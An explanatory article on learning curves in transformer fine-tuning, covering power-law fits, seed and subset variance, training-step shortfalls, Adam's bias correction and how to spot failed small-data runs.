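# Learning curves in fine-tuning: how the accuracy and run-to-run spread of pretrained transformers change with the amount of training data

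## What a fine-tuning learning curve shows

In machine learning, a learning curve plots a model's performance on a task against the number of examples it trained on. People mainly use it to estimate how much additional data would improve performance, such as what another 500 labelled examples would add to the first 500. For language models, the training is mostly fine-tuning, in which a model already trained on general text is trained further on one task, such as sorting emails by topic. Accuracy usually climbs fast over the first tens or hundreds of examples and then flattens. Repeated runs of the same training also tend to agree more closely as the number of examples grows.

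### How fine-tuning works

A transformer is a type of neural network, and most current language models are transformers. It computes an output from a text using millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Pretraining sets these weights by training the network to predict words in a very large amount of text. Much of the early research on fine-tuning used BERT, a 2018 Google model pretrained to predict hidden words in sentences. Its base version has about 110 million weights.

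Fine-tuning then continues training on labelled examples, each a text paired with the right answer. With a model like BERT, the experimenter usually adds a small output layer with one output per possible label and random initial weights. A chat-style model such as Meta's Llama 3.1 can write its answer as text, so it needs no new layer. Full fine-tuning lets all the weights change. LoRA, which uses fewer computing resources, keeps the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices.

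Training processes the examples in batches, often of 16 or 32, and adjusts the weights slightly after each batch to reduce the error on it. Each update is called a step, and one pass over all the training examples is an epoch. With batches of 32, three epochs take 12 steps on 100 examples (4 per epoch) and 600 steps on 6,400 examples (200 per epoch). A model trained on a smaller dataset therefore gets fewer updates if the batch size and number of epochs stay the same.

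To find out whether the training worked, the experimenter sets aside some labelled examples as a test set, which the model never trains on. Accuracy is the share of test examples the model gets right. In the example from Google's *Machine Learning Glossary*, 40 correct out of 50 is an accuracy of 80%. The experimenter also sets aside a separate validation set to help make decisions such as when to stop training.

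Two training runs on the same examples rarely end with exactly the same score. *Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning* (2020) traces the randomness to the initial weights of the new layer, the order of the examples, and dropout, which switches off a random part of the network at each step. The computer generates these random choices from a starting number called the seed, so a different seed gives a different run. The spread is the standard deviation of the score across repeated runs. It is "seed spread" when every run uses the same examples and "subset spread" when each run uses a new sample.

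### Two graphs with one name

To draw a learning curve, the experimenter picks several training-set sizes, say 100, 400, 1,600 and 6,400 examples, trains a fresh copy of the pretrained model at each size, and evaluates every copy on the same test set. Each point comes from a complete training run, and the horizontal axis is n, the number of training examples.

Strictly speaking, a learning curve is an average. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (Viering and Loog, 2021) defines its value at n as the expected error over all the training sets of n examples that one could draw for the task. Experimenters can't compute this, so they plot an estimate. A single run per size gives a rough estimate, because one sample of 100 examples may be unusually helpful or unusually poor.

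"Learning curve" can also mean a plot of loss (the quantity that training reduces) and accuracy over the steps or epochs of one training run. Hugging Face's *Understanding Learning Curves*, part of a widely used course on transformers, uses the term this way. Wang's *Learning Curves*, a lesson at Imperial College London, does too, but warns students that the term can also mean performance across dataset sizes. Viering and Loog call the plot over training time a training curve, which avoids the ambiguity. *LCDB 1.1* (Yan, Mohr and Viering, 2025) calls curves over training time "epoch-wise" and curves over dataset size "sample-wise".

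Confusing a training curve with a learning curve can lead to a bad decision about labelling. Mohr and van Rijn (2022), in *Learning Curves for Decision Making in Supervised Machine Learning*, point out that the number of examples is fixed along a training curve. When that curve goes flat, the model has learned about as much as it will from those examples. Along a learning curve, the model gets more examples and so more information. A training curve on 100 examples can be flat from the fifth epoch on, and accuracy may still jump when the number of examples increases to 400.

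### Three regions

The standard description of the learning curve's shape comes from Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*. They trained networks from scratch for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition, using training subsets that roughly doubled in size at each step. They divided the curve into three regions. It starts flat, because the model has too few examples to do better than guessing. Error then declines steadily as each new example helps the model with unseen ones. Finally, the curve reaches a plateau, where more data cannot reduce the error further.

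A pretrained model's learning curve can start above chance. Je and Raffel (2025), in *Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-tuning*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a model with eight billion weights, on 30 tasks at seven sizes from 50 to 5,000 examples. Its zero-shot score, measured before any training on the task, was already 85% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. On a task of identifying digits drawn in text characters, it was 9%, about what guessing among ten digits would give. Fine-tuning raised the scores to 90% on BoolQ and 94% on the digits.

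The length of the flat start varied just as much. On some of the 30 tasks, accuracy barely moved at the small sizes and then rose sharply. On others it had already risen at 50 examples, so any flat part was below the smallest size measured. A flat start can also be an artefact. Hestness and colleagues found that with poor training settings or a poor starting point, a network could do no better than guessing on a dataset large enough for it to do much better.

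The error at which the curve levels off is called the floor, and it remains however much data of the same kind is added. Some of it comes from texts that do not settle which label is right, so even a perfect predictor would get some of them wrong. Some comes from incorrect labels. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) notes that benchmark scores level off below 100% because some questions are ambiguous or have wrong recorded answers. The model also contributes, since a network of fixed size can run out of capacity. Changing the model or correcting the labels can therefore lower the floor.

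It is harder to tell whether a flat stretch of the curve is the error floor. Hestness and colleagues reached the plateau only on toy problems, not on any real application, so that part of their sketch was an extrapolation. Je and Raffel saw performance level off on most tasks before 2,500 to 5,000 examples. But Mohr and van Rijn also describe intermediate plateaus, where a curve stays almost level for a while and then improves again.

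Some curves do not fit this description. Yan and colleagues found that about 14% of the curves in their database either got significantly worse at some point as data was added or broke the pattern of shrinking gains. Their learners were mostly classical ones trained on tabular data, so the percentage does not carry over to transformers, though transformers could also produce such curves. In *Train After You Measure* (2026), which covers fine-tuning on one person's email labels, a model with 0.8 billion weights gained 36.3 points per 100 labels over the first interval, then 3.0, 7.4 and 0.7, and then lost 2.4. The final drop may be chance, and uneven gains like those in the middle are fairly typical of a single small experiment.

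### The inverse power law

The usual formula for the curve is the inverse power law:

error(n) = floor + b × n^(−c)

Here error(n) is the share of test examples that the model gets wrong after training on n examples, so accuracy is 1 − error(n). The term b × n^(−c) is the reducible error, the part above the floor that more data can remove. The number b is what the reducible error would be at n = 1 if the formula held for so little data. The exponent c sets how fast the reducible error shrinks as n grows. Multiplying n by any factor k multiplies the reducible error by k^(−c), whatever the starting n.

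An invented curve makes this concrete. Let the floor be 0.08, b be 1.2 and c be 0.5:

error(n) = 0.08 + 1.2 × n^(−0.5)

| Examples (n) | Reducible error | Total error | Accuracy | Gain over the row above | Gain per 100 added labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12% | 20% | 80% | | |
| 400 | 6% | 14% | 86% | 6 points | 2 points |
| 1,600 | 3% | 11% | 89% | 3 points | 0.25 points |
| 6,400 | 1.5% | 9.5% | 90.5% | 1.5 points | 0.03 points |

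Each fourfold increase in data halves the reducible error, so it raises accuracy by half as much as the previous increase did. It also requires four times as many new labels as the previous increase, so the gain per label falls to an eighth of what it was. Accuracy approaches 92% but does not reach it.

The formula describes the steady decline in error and the approach to the plateau, but not the flat start before them. At n = 1 the invented curve gives an impossible error of 128%, and for a task with two equally common labels its error stays above the 50% expected from guessing until about nine examples.

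The exponent c strongly affects how much data a model needs. Halving the reducible error takes 2^(1/c) times as much data, which is 4 times at c = 0.5 and 16 times at c = 0.25. *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy* (Hestness, Ardalani and Diamos, 2019) treats an exponent close to 0.5 as a sign that models learn the task quickly from small datasets. The 2017 measurements on networks trained from scratch gave lower exponents, between 0.07 and 0.35. For fine-tuning, *Ladder Up, Memory Down* (Zheng, Cerisara and colleagues, 2025) fitted the same formula to models trained on 100,000 to 500,000 mathematics problems and found exponents of 0.22 to 0.27, though one fit had a 95% interval of 0.10 to 0.48. These exponents describe loss on a very large dataset, so they are a weak guide to accuracy on a few hundred labels. Still, the invented curve uses 0.5 because it makes the arithmetic easy, and models may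 well learn real tasks more slowly.

Viering and Loog list fourteen formulas that researchers have tried on learning curves and conclude that no universal model exists. The power law with a floor often fits well, but exponential curves sometimes fit better. *When Scaling Meets LLM Finetuning* (2024) proposes a power law specifically for fine-tuning large language models, but describes the scaling as highly dependent on the task and the data.

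### Loss and accuracy

A learning curve can plot either loss or accuracy, and the choice changes its shape. For classification, the loss is usually cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right answer, averaged over the examples. Any change in these probabilities affects the loss, but it affects accuracy only if an answer switches between right and wrong.

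Loss can keep falling after accuracy has stopped changing. Hugging Face gives the example of a classifier that tells cats from dogs and assigns a picture of a dog a 0.3 probability of being a dog. If further training raises this to 0.4, the answer is still "cat" and accuracy is the same, but the loss on that picture falls from 1.20 to 0.92. Loss also falls when the answer is already right. If the probability rises from 0.6 to 0.9, the loss falls from 0.51 to 0.11.

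Validation loss can also rise while accuracy improves, because cross-entropy is very high for confident mistakes. An example where the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.001 adds 6.9 to the total loss, as much as about 66 examples where it gives the right answer 0.9. *Switchcraft* (2026) reports results from fine-tuning DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, with 20 seeds. Validation loss reached its minimum at epoch 4 or 5 and then rose, while the F1 score, which like accuracy depends only on the final answers, kept improving slightly until it settled at about 0.91. In *Why Does Train-Validation Separation Emerge?* (2026), average validation loss across 15 runs nearly tripled after its minimum, from 0.900 to 2.555, while average accuracy rose from 58.7% to 64.3%.

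Both of those are training curves, but the arithmetic is the same when n is on the horizontal axis. A floor or exponent estimated from loss does not apply to accuracy. Zheng and colleagues note that earlier work preferred to measure fine-tuning by accuracy, which is normally the measure that matters to someone deciding how much data to label.

### Diminishing returns and falling spread

People commonly claim that returns diminish, meaning that each added example improves accuracy by less than the one before it. Every inverse power law curve with positive b and c has this property, so a good fit over a few points is poor evidence for the claim. The tasks on which Llama's accuracy stayed flat and then jumped are exceptions at small n. People also claim that the spread between runs falls as n grows. This needs separate evidence, because the formula describes only average accuracy.

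Grießhaber, Maucher and Vu (2020), in *Fine-tuning BERT for Low-Resource Natural Language Understanding via Active Learning*, fine-tuned BERT for three epochs on growing portions of several language-understanding datasets. Adding data raised accuracy much more when the training set was small than when it was already large, where the gain was marginal. The variation between runs generally shrank as the training set grew, but they had only three runs per setting, too few to estimate a standard deviation reliably. In the simulated small-data sets, every run also used the same first n examples, so the spread there reflects only differences between random seeds and doesn't measure how much the result depends on which examples are labeled.

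*Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) used far more BERT runs and also found that changing only the seed moved the score considerably, especially on the smaller datasets. Those datasets were different tasks, though, so they differed in more than size. *SFT-TA* (2025) reports results for language models fine-tuned to find themes in text, with 100, 200, 300, 600 and 900 examples. Most of the improvement came between 100 and 300 examples, and adding more mainly reduced the variability across runs. These results cover a single task at five sizes, and the score is a win rate, not accuracy.

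## Setting up the runs at each data size

Each score on a learning curve depends on the training method as well as the number of training examples. A bad set-up can make the curve too steep, too noisy, or stuck at chance accuracy for the first few sizes, and each of these is easy to mistake for an effect of the data. The experimenter has to choose the test set, the sizes, the subsets, the validation examples and the training recipe, in that order, and the training recipe causes most of the problems.

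### Test set and sizes

The experimenter should set aside one test set before drawing any training examples and use it at every size. Otherwise, part of the difference between two points on the curve may come from one test set being easier than the other. Je and Raffel used one test set per task, with up to 5,000 examples, for all seven sizes.

Small projects rarely have that many test examples, and a small test set makes it hard to see small differences along the curve. The development set of RTE, a widely used task of judging whether one text implies another, has 278 examples. At 80% accuracy, the standard error with that few examples is about 2.4 points, compared with 0.6 points for 5,000. Comparisons between two training sizes are usually somewhat less noisy than this, because a question that is hard for one model tends to be hard for the other.

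The sizes should grow by a roughly constant ratio, as in 50, 100, 200, 500 and 1,000. Under the inverse power law, the reducible error shrinks by the same factor every time n doubles, so these sizes capture the steep part of the curve without using many runs on the flat part. Sizes of 200, 400, 600, 800 and 1,000 would miss the region where accuracy usually changes most. If the model can answer without training, its zero-shot score gives a point at n = 0, which later helps identify runs where fine-tuning made the model worse.

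### Nested or independent subsets

The training subsets can be nested, so that the 50 examples are part of the 100, the 100 are part of the 200, and so on, or the experimenter can draw an independent sample at each size.

Nested subsets imitate a labelling project, where people add to the examples they already have, so the difference between two neighbouring points is the effect of adding those particular examples. But an unlucky first 50 examples stay in every larger set, so a single nested sequence can give a smooth curve that is too low for its first several points. Independent subsets don't carry an unlucky draw from one size to the next. With one independent draw per size, the curve looks more jagged, which gives a fair picture of how much the choice of examples matters.

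A good compromise is to shuffle all the available examples, take the first 50, 100, 200 and so on, and repeat with several new shuffles. Each shuffle gives one curve, in which each training set contains all the smaller ones. The average of these curves estimates the expected error that Viering and Loog use to define a learning curve, and the differences between them show how much the results vary with the choice of training examples.

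Random subsets overlap more as they approach the size of the full pool. Two random draws of 4,000 examples from a pool of 5,000 share 3,200 on average, so their scores will agree more closely than scores from two separately collected sets would. At the full pool there is only one possible subset, so the spread between subsets is zero. Small subsets can miss rare classes. If a class makes up 5% of examples, a random draw of 50 contains none of it about 8% of the time. The experimenter can fix the class proportions in each draw, but that makes the results at small sizes look a little better than they would if the examples to label were chosen at random.

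### Validation examples are part of the budget

The validation set needs labels too. A run with 50 training examples and another 200 for choosing settings or when to stop requires 250 labels. If the curve is meant to guide labelling, that run's point belongs at 250 on the horizontal axis.

Je and Raffel capped the validation set at 20% of the training set, so a run on 50 examples had at most 10 for validation. With 10 examples, accuracy can only move in steps of 10 points, so many versions of a model will tie. Je and Raffel therefore kept the version with the lowest validation loss, which is a finer measure than accuracy but still very noisy at this size.

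*Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning* is less strict. For its larger tasks, it cuts the training set to 1,000 examples and uses another 1,000 for validation, so someone with 1,000 labels in total should not expect to match its scores. The paper also simulates choosing the best of many seeds by repeatedly drawing a number of runs from a stock of 50 and keeping the one with the highest validation score. As the number of runs drawn increased, the winner's expected validation score rose, but its test score eventually fell because the winner was partly lucky on the validation set. The paper recommends 5 or 10 runs.

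### Fewer examples also means fewer steps

Many recipes train for a fixed number of epochs, often three because the original BERT paper recommended it. With batches of 32, smaller subsets then get fewer training steps, as the middle column shows.

| Training examples | Steps in 3 epochs | Epochs in 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6 | 250 |
| 100 | 12 | 125 |
| 200 | 21 | 71 |
| 500 | 48 | 31 |
| 1,000 | 96 | 16 |
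| 5,000 | 471 | 3 |

Six steps is very little training, so poor accuracy at 50 examples under this recipe could mean either that the model needed more examples or that it just needed more updates.

Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020), in *On the Stability of Fine-Tuning BERT*, separated the effect of dataset size from that of the number of training steps. At the time, researchers commonly blamed small datasets for the large variation in BERT's results between seeds. The experiment used BERT-large and three tasks: CoLA (is this sentence grammatical?), MRPC (do these two sentences mean the same?) and QNLI (does this paragraph contain the answer to the question?). The full training sets had 8,551, 3,669 and 104,744 examples, respectively. Mosbach and colleagues sampled 1,000 examples from each and trained with 25 seeds, first for three epochs and then, in separate runs, for as many steps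 as three epochs on the full dataset would take.

Training on the reduced data for three epochs produced many more failed runs than training on the full data. A failed run is one that ended no better than always guessing the most common class. When the reduced-data runs took as many steps as the full-data runs, none failed on MRPC or QNLI, one failed on CoLA, and the spread was nearly back to its full-data level. Average performance was still lower than with the full data on all three tasks. Having fewer examples therefore lowered accuracy, and most of the instability came from training for too few steps.

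The paper concludes that dataset size itself has nothing to do with stability. The experiment only went down to 1,000 examples, so that conclusion is too strong for anyone working with 50. It also used one sample per task, so it measured the spread between seeds but not between subsets. The matched step count is extreme for QNLI. At the paper's batch size of 16, three epochs of the full QNLI set take about 19,600 steps, which is over 300 passes through the 1,000 examples, compared with about 11 passes for MRPC.

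*Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning* tested longer training with a more practical method. For each task it tried 200, 400, 800, 1,600 and 3,200 steps, picked the step count with the best validation score, and ran 20 seeds with it. The largest change was on MNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. With 1,000 examples, training for three epochs (96 steps) gave 52.2% accuracy with a spread of 4.2 points, while longer training gave 67.5% with a spread of 1.1.

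Guessing on MNLI gives about 33% accuracy, so an average of 52.2% would not have looked like failure. An experimenter checking only for failed runs would have concluded that training on 1,000 examples gives 52% accuracy.

The same paper ran some tasks with both 1,000 examples and the full training set, which shows how too few training steps change the shape of a learning curve. The third task, STS-B, is to rate how similar two sentences are. Each task has its own metric, but all scores are out of 100.

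| Task | Recipe | Score with 1,000 examples | Score with all examples | Gain from more data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC | 3 epochs | 80.5 | 90.8 | 10.3 |
| MRPC | Longer | 83.8 | 90.5 | 6.7 |
| STS-B | 3 epochs | 84.7 | 89.0 | 4.3 |
| STS-B | Longer | 88.0 | 89.6 | 1.6 |
| CoLA | 3 epochs | 45.9 | 63.0 | 17.1 |
| CoLA | Longer | 48.8 | 62.4 | 13.6 |

Training longer helped at 1,000 examples and made almost no difference at full size. Someone using the three-epoch curve to decide whether to label more data would therefore have overestimated the gain by a factor of about 2.7 on STS-B and 1.3 on CoLA.

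### What goes wrong inside a failed run

Training computes a gradient for each weight, which is how much the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. The computation starts at the output and works back through the layers. In the vanishing gradient problem, the gradients become tiny on the way back and the lower layers stop learning.

Mosbach and colleagues compared a failed and a successful run on RTE layer by layer. In the failed run, only the top layers had gradients of a useful size. In the successful run, the lower layers also started with small gradients, but these began to grow after about 70 steps and ended nearly 100 times as large as in the failed run. The comparison covers one pair of runs, though RoBERTa and ALBERT, two relatives of BERT, behaved in the same way. It fits the finding about step counts, since three epochs on 100 examples with a batch size of 16 would end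 after 21 steps, long before the lower-layer gradients began to grow in the successful run.

The training loss of the failed runs stayed close to 0.69, which is −ln(1/2), the loss of a model that gives each of two answers a probability of one half. The failed models had not learned even their training examples, so overfitting cannot explain the failures. Mosbach and colleagues concluded that the optimisation problem came first and caused the models to forget what they had learned in pretraining, whereas a popular theory held that the forgetting caused the failures. The failed models did get worse at predicting hidden words, but restoring about 10 of the 24 layers was often enough to undo the damage.

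Bui and Wang (2026), in *Dynamic Scaled Gradient Descent for Stable Fine-Tuning for Classifications*, offer a different account of why the gradients are so small. Each update averages the gradients of the examples in a batch. If the model has drifted towards always giving one answer, the examples it gets right push it further that way, the examples it gets wrong push it back, and the two can cancel out. In a failed run they examined, these two groups of gradients pointed in opposing directions in 90% of steps, while the conflict was much milder in a successful run. This could also explain why failed runs so often end with the same answer for every input. The two accounts are compatible, since cancellation near the output would leave little gradient to pass down to earlier layers.

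### Adam's missing bias correction

Early BERT experiments had a second problem, which came from the optimiser, the algorithm that turns gradients into weight updates. The standard choice is Adam. It keeps a running average m of the gradient g and a running average v of the squared gradient:

m_t = β₁ × m_(t−1) + (1 − β₁) × g_t

v_t = β₂ × v_(t−1) + (1 − β₂) × g_t²

Here t is the step number, and β₁ and β₂ are usually 0.9 and 0.999. Each weight then moves by α × m_t / √v_t, where α is the learning rate, which sets the size of the steps. (Adam also adds a tiny constant to the denominator, which does not matter here.)

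Both averages start at zero, so they are too small at first. If the gradient were the same g at every step, then m_t would be (1 − β₁^t) × g and v_t would be (1 − β₂^t) × g². Adam's bias correction divides m_t by (1 − β₁^t) and v_t by (1 − β₂^t) to undo this. Putting the corrected averages into the update gives

α × [√(1 − β₂^t) / (1 − β₁^t)] × m_t / √v_t

so the correction amounts to multiplying the learning rate by the factor in square brackets. This holds whatever the gradients do. The constant gradient only helps to show why the averages start too small.

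At the first step, the correction factor is √0.001 / 0.1, or about 0.32. It falls to about 0.15 around step 12, then climbs slowly towards 1, reaching 0.31 at step 100 and 0.80 at step 1,000. The version of Adam that came with BERT left the correction out, so its learning rate was about 3 times the corrected value at the first step, 6.5 times around step 12 and 1.3 times at step 1,000.

The missing correction harms short runs most. BERT recipes usually raise the learning rate from zero over the first 10% of steps, called the warm-up, and then lower it again. In a short run, the warm-up ends just when the correction matters most.

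| Length of run | End of warm-up | Excess learning rate there, without correction |
|---|---|---|
| 96 steps | Step 10 | 6.5 times |
| 600 steps | Step 60 | 4.1 times |
| 20,000 steps | Step 2,000 | 1.1 times |

With a nominal learning rate of 0.00002, a 96-step run would peak at about 0.00013. When the number of epochs was fixed, cutting the data therefore also raised the actual learning rate, so the runs with little data used worse training settings than the runs with more data.

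*Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning* compared runs with and without Adam's bias correction, using 50 seeds on each of four small tasks. Without the correction, 48% of the runs on RTE scored below 55% accuracy, which is close to guessing. With it, results varied much less between runs on all four tasks. On the full MNLI dataset, where training takes many thousands of steps, the correction made no difference.

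Mosbach and colleagues found the same for BERT and ALBERT on RTE, but RoBERTa benefited less. One likely reason is that they trained RoBERTa with β₂ = 0.98. With that value, leaving out the correction raises the learning rate to at most about 1.6 times its corrected value.

Their recommended recipe combines both remedies, using Adam with bias correction, a learning rate of 0.00002, a 10% warm-up and 20 epochs instead of three. Over 25 seeds, the spread on CoLA fell from 25.6 points to 1.8 and the average score rose from 45.6 to 62.1. On RTE, the spread fell only from 4.5 to 2.7, while average accuracy rose from 50.9% to 67.3%. The old recipe's spread on RTE was modest because its average run was no better than guessing, and failed runs have similar scores.

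### Which faults remain

The missing correction now matters mainly when reading older results or running old code. Laing and Orvieto (2025) write in *Simplifying Adam* that practical implementations of Adam now all include the correction, and Hugging Face changed its default in July 2019.

Laing and Orvieto argue for dropping Adam's bias correction again. When they pretrained a language model with a warm-up and a well-chosen learning rate, the best result was the same with and without it. But their run covered 2.5 billion tokens, and the correction had faded for most of it. The correction never fades in a fine-tuning run of 100 steps, so this is not a good reason to switch it off there. Their results do support the reading that the correction only changes the learning rate, and that a lower rate could have the same effect.

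The correction does not fix the step shortage, which has nothing to do with the optimiser. The MNLI result above (52.2% against 67.5%) came from runs that used the correction. Any recipe that trains for the same number of epochs at every data size still has this problem.

Some runs also still fail. Bui and Wang followed the guidelines from both 2020 papers and ran 10 seeds on each of six tasks. The spread averaged 11.1 points with RoBERTa-large and 2.4 with Llama-3.2-1B, a small and more recent model. Their own method, which gives less weight to examples the model already gets right, especially early in training, cut the RoBERTa spread to 1.4 points and raised average accuracy from 78.7% to 85.8%. The 11.1 points may overstate the problem, because researchers who propose a new method don't always tune the old one as carefully, and the guidelines came mainly from work on BERT. In further tests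 on one task, LoRA and two similar methods varied less between runs than full fine-tuning, but some of their runs still failed.

Larger models can fail too, at least on bad data. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) trained Llama-2 on a task with 40% of the labels flipped. Of three additional seeds, one showed no harm, one lost 11% and one collapsed.

### Choosing the learning rate and the number of steps

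Several recent experiments fix the number of training steps across data sizes instead of the number of epochs. *Train on Validation (ToV)* (2025), which fine-tunes language models with LoRA, sets the number of epochs to 16,384 divided by n, the number of training examples. With batches of 16, every run takes 1,024 steps, whether it has 1,024 examples or 8,192. *Amortized Nonlinear Variable Selection with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2026), which trains a model for a statistical problem, also fixes the number of steps across six nested training sets, so a larger set adds distinct data without adding optimisation steps.

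Using a fixed number of steps carries the opposite risk on very small datasets. *Cross-Device Transfer of a Hospital-Trained Fetal Head Circumference Model* (2026) fine-tuned an ultrasound model for 600 steps at every data size. Fine-tuning on two images made the measurements significantly worse than not fine-tuning, because the network saw the same two heads over and over. From four images upward, accuracy improved steadily. *JetParticle-JEPA* (2026), which classified particle collisions, found that the best number of steps rose with dataset size, and that fewer steps led to undertraining and more to overfitting, though it had only one run per setting. Neither experiment is about language, but there is no obvious reason why text models would avoid these problems.

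The safest design is probably to set a generous limit on steps and use the validation set to choose which checkpoint to keep. Je and Raffel did this with Llama 3.1 8B. They used full fine-tuning, batches of 32, a learning rate of 0.00001 and at most 500 steps, and stopped early when validation loss had not improved for 20 checks in a row. This allows up to 250 epochs at 50 examples but only about three at 5,000, so a limit like this could leave models undertrained at the largest sizes and make the curve flatten too early. Rerunning the largest size with twice as many steps would show whether this happens.

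The learning rate needs its own search because it can change accuracy as much as the amount of data does. In *One Rate Is Not Enough* (2026), LoRA on LLaMA-2-7B reached an average accuracy of 77.6% with a learning rate of 0.0002, but only 66.2% at 0.00005 and 61.1% at 0.0005. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) recommends tuning the learning rate first when computing power is limited, keeping the batch small or medium, and leaving longer training until last. That advice assumes a reasonable number of training steps, which a three-epoch run on 100 examples does not have.

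Published defaults are a starting point for the learning-rate search. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tested nine models from two families on four customer datasets. They found that the best learning rate was about 0.001 for LoRA and 0.00003 for full fine-tuning, and that almost all the instability appeared at 0.003. But their LoRA default is five times the best rate in *One Rate Is Not Enough*, and twice a rate that did serious damage there. The best rate depends on other training settings, such as how strongly LoRA scales its added matrices. O'Neill and colleagues trained on 5,000 to 15,000 examples, so their defaults are untested on a few hundred.

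O'Neill and colleagues also disagree with the 2020 advice on how long to train. Mosbach and colleagues trained BERT for 20 epochs, to almost zero training loss, and saw no drop in accuracy from overfitting. O'Neill and colleagues found that validation loss was lowest at about two epochs and then rose, although graders rated the models' answers on the task at least as good after eight epochs as after two. However, one model's score on a general test of following instructions fell from 0.73 after two epochs to 0.34 after eight. This hardly matters for a model that only has to sort texts into classes, but it is a reason to train a chat model that also has to do other things no longer than the task needs.

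Searching over three learning rates and three step limits at six sizes, with five seeds each, takes 270 runs. Most of these are short, but the experimenter can save compute by searching only at the smallest and largest sizes and using the results to choose settings for the sizes between them. If the best settings at the two ends are far apart, one recipe won't suit the whole curve. The experimenter should choose the learning rate on validation data before looking at the test set.

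### Signs that a small-data point is a training failure

- The training loss ends close to where a guessing model would be. With equally common classes, that is the logarithm of the number of classes: 0.69 for two, 1.10 for three. With unequal classes it is lower, about 0.63 for a 68/32 split.
- The model gives the same answer to every test example, or its accuracy equals the share of the most common class. On other metrics, guessing can look better or worse than it is. Mosbach and colleagues list a guessing score of 0.75 for MRPC, which uses F1, and 0 for CoLA, which uses a correlation coefficient.
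- The scores from different seeds fall into two groups, one of them near guessing. Two failed runs at 50% among ten runs that otherwise reach 83% give an average of 76% and a spread of about 14 points. The average then describes none of the runs, and the number of failures is worth reporting separately.
- The seeds agree closely, but on a score near guessing. A small spread is good news only if the average is well above that level.
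- The run had fewer than about 200 steps, or the training loss was still falling when it ended.
- The score is below the model's zero-shot score, or below the score at a smaller size by more than the spread between runs.
- The best learning rate was the highest or lowest one tried, so a better one may lie outside the range.
- Training again on the same examples with four times as many steps, or a learning rate three times lower, raises the score by several points. This is the most direct test, and on a few hundred examples it is cheap enough to run on every suspicious point.

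## Measuring how much results vary between runs

Even when no run fails, ten runs on 200 examples each can score anywhere from 78% to 84%. The difference comes partly from the seed, partly from which 200 examples each run received, and partly from the test set, which is only a sample of the texts the model will have to handle. If two runs with the same amount of training data often differ by three points, a two-point rise between two training set sizes on a learning curve is weak evidence that the extra data helped.

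### Separating the seed from the examples

When every run uses a new sample of examples and a new seed, the scores vary for both reasons. If the two effects are roughly independent, their variances (the squares of their spreads) add. For example, if the seed alone causes a spread of 1.5 points and the choice of examples alone causes a spread of 2 points, the scores would have a spread of √(1.5² + 2²) = 2.5 points.

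To estimate the two effects separately at one training size, the experimenter can draw several subsets and train several times on each. With five subsets and four seeds per subset, the calculation goes like this:

1. Take the variance of the four scores within each subset and average the five results. This is the seed variance.
2. Average the four scores within each subset, then take the variance of the five averages.
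3. Subtract a quarter of the seed variance from the result of step 2, because an average of four runs still carries a quarter of it. The remainder is the variance due to the examples.

Suppose step 1 gives 2.25 and step 2 gives 4.56. The variance due to the examples is 4.56 − 0.56 = 4.0, which is a spread of 2 points. This estimate can be negative when the choice of examples has too little effect to measure with this many runs.

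This design estimates the average less precisely than using a new subset for every run. In the example above, the average of the 20 runs has a standard error of 0.96 points, because the choice of subset affects all four runs on it. Twenty runs on 20 different subsets would reduce the standard error to 0.56. A reasonable plan is to use the five-by-four design at one small and one large size, and a new subset for every run at the sizes between them.

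### What the seed changes

The random seed affects the initial weights, data order and dropout, and it is hard to say which matters most because their effects on the spread do not add up. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* trained BERT-large with every combination of 25 initialisations and 25 data orders on each of three small tasks, and with 15 of each on a larger task, for 2,100 runs in total. The initialisations differed only in the output layer, which holds 2,048 of the model's 340 million weights. On MRPC, the spread over all combinations was 0.061 on a scale from 0 to 1. It still averaged 0.058 with the initial weights fixed and 0.059 with the data order fixed, so fixing either one removed at most a tenth of the variance.

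*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) shows a similar pattern for a language model with 300 million weights trained from scratch. Over five runs, the spread in loss was 0.0076 when only the initial weights changed, 0.0072 when only the data order changed, and 0.0082 when both changed. If the two effects were independent, changing both would give a spread of about 0.0105, but five runs are too few for a firm comparison. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (Jordan, 2023) supports the likely explanation that training is so sensitive to its starting conditions that almost any small change leads to a different final model. For a learning curve, it is simplest to change all the random choices in every run.

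Some seeds seem to give better results than others. In the BERT experiment, one initialisation ranked first on CoLA and RTE, second on MRPC and third on SST, the task of judging whether a sentence from a film review is positive. Jordan fine-tuned BERT-base 1,000 times on MRPC to test whether runs with high validation scores also do well on new data. The 15% of runs with the best validation scores had an average test score only 0.09 points above the average for all runs. With BERT-large, however, validation and test scores rose and fell together, because some runs produced better models than others.

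### Noise from the test set

A test set may happen to be easier or harder than the texts the model will later be used on. This shifts the measured accuracy of all runs up or down together, so it does not appear in the spread between them, and adding runs does not reduce it. With accuracy a and m test examples, the standard error from this source is √(a(1 − a)/m).

The test set also adds noise to each run separately. Two models can be equally good over all possible texts and still get different test examples right. This noise does appear in the spread between runs. Let p_i be the share of runs that get test example i wrong. If the runs differ only by chance on each example, the variance of their test scores is

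(1/m²) × Σ p_i(1 − p_i)

Jordan proved that subtracting this from the measured variance and multiplying the result by m/(m − 1) gives an unbiased estimate of the variance in true accuracy between runs.

Comparing pairs of runs gives the test-set variance without the sum over examples. The chance that exactly one of two runs gets example i right is 2p_i(1 − p_i). The variance is therefore d/(2m), where d is the share of test examples that exactly one of two runs gets right, averaged over all pairs of runs. In a two-class task, d is the share of examples on which the two runs give different answers. With d = 8%, the test set alone produces a spread of 1.2 points on 277 examples and 0.3 points on 5,000.

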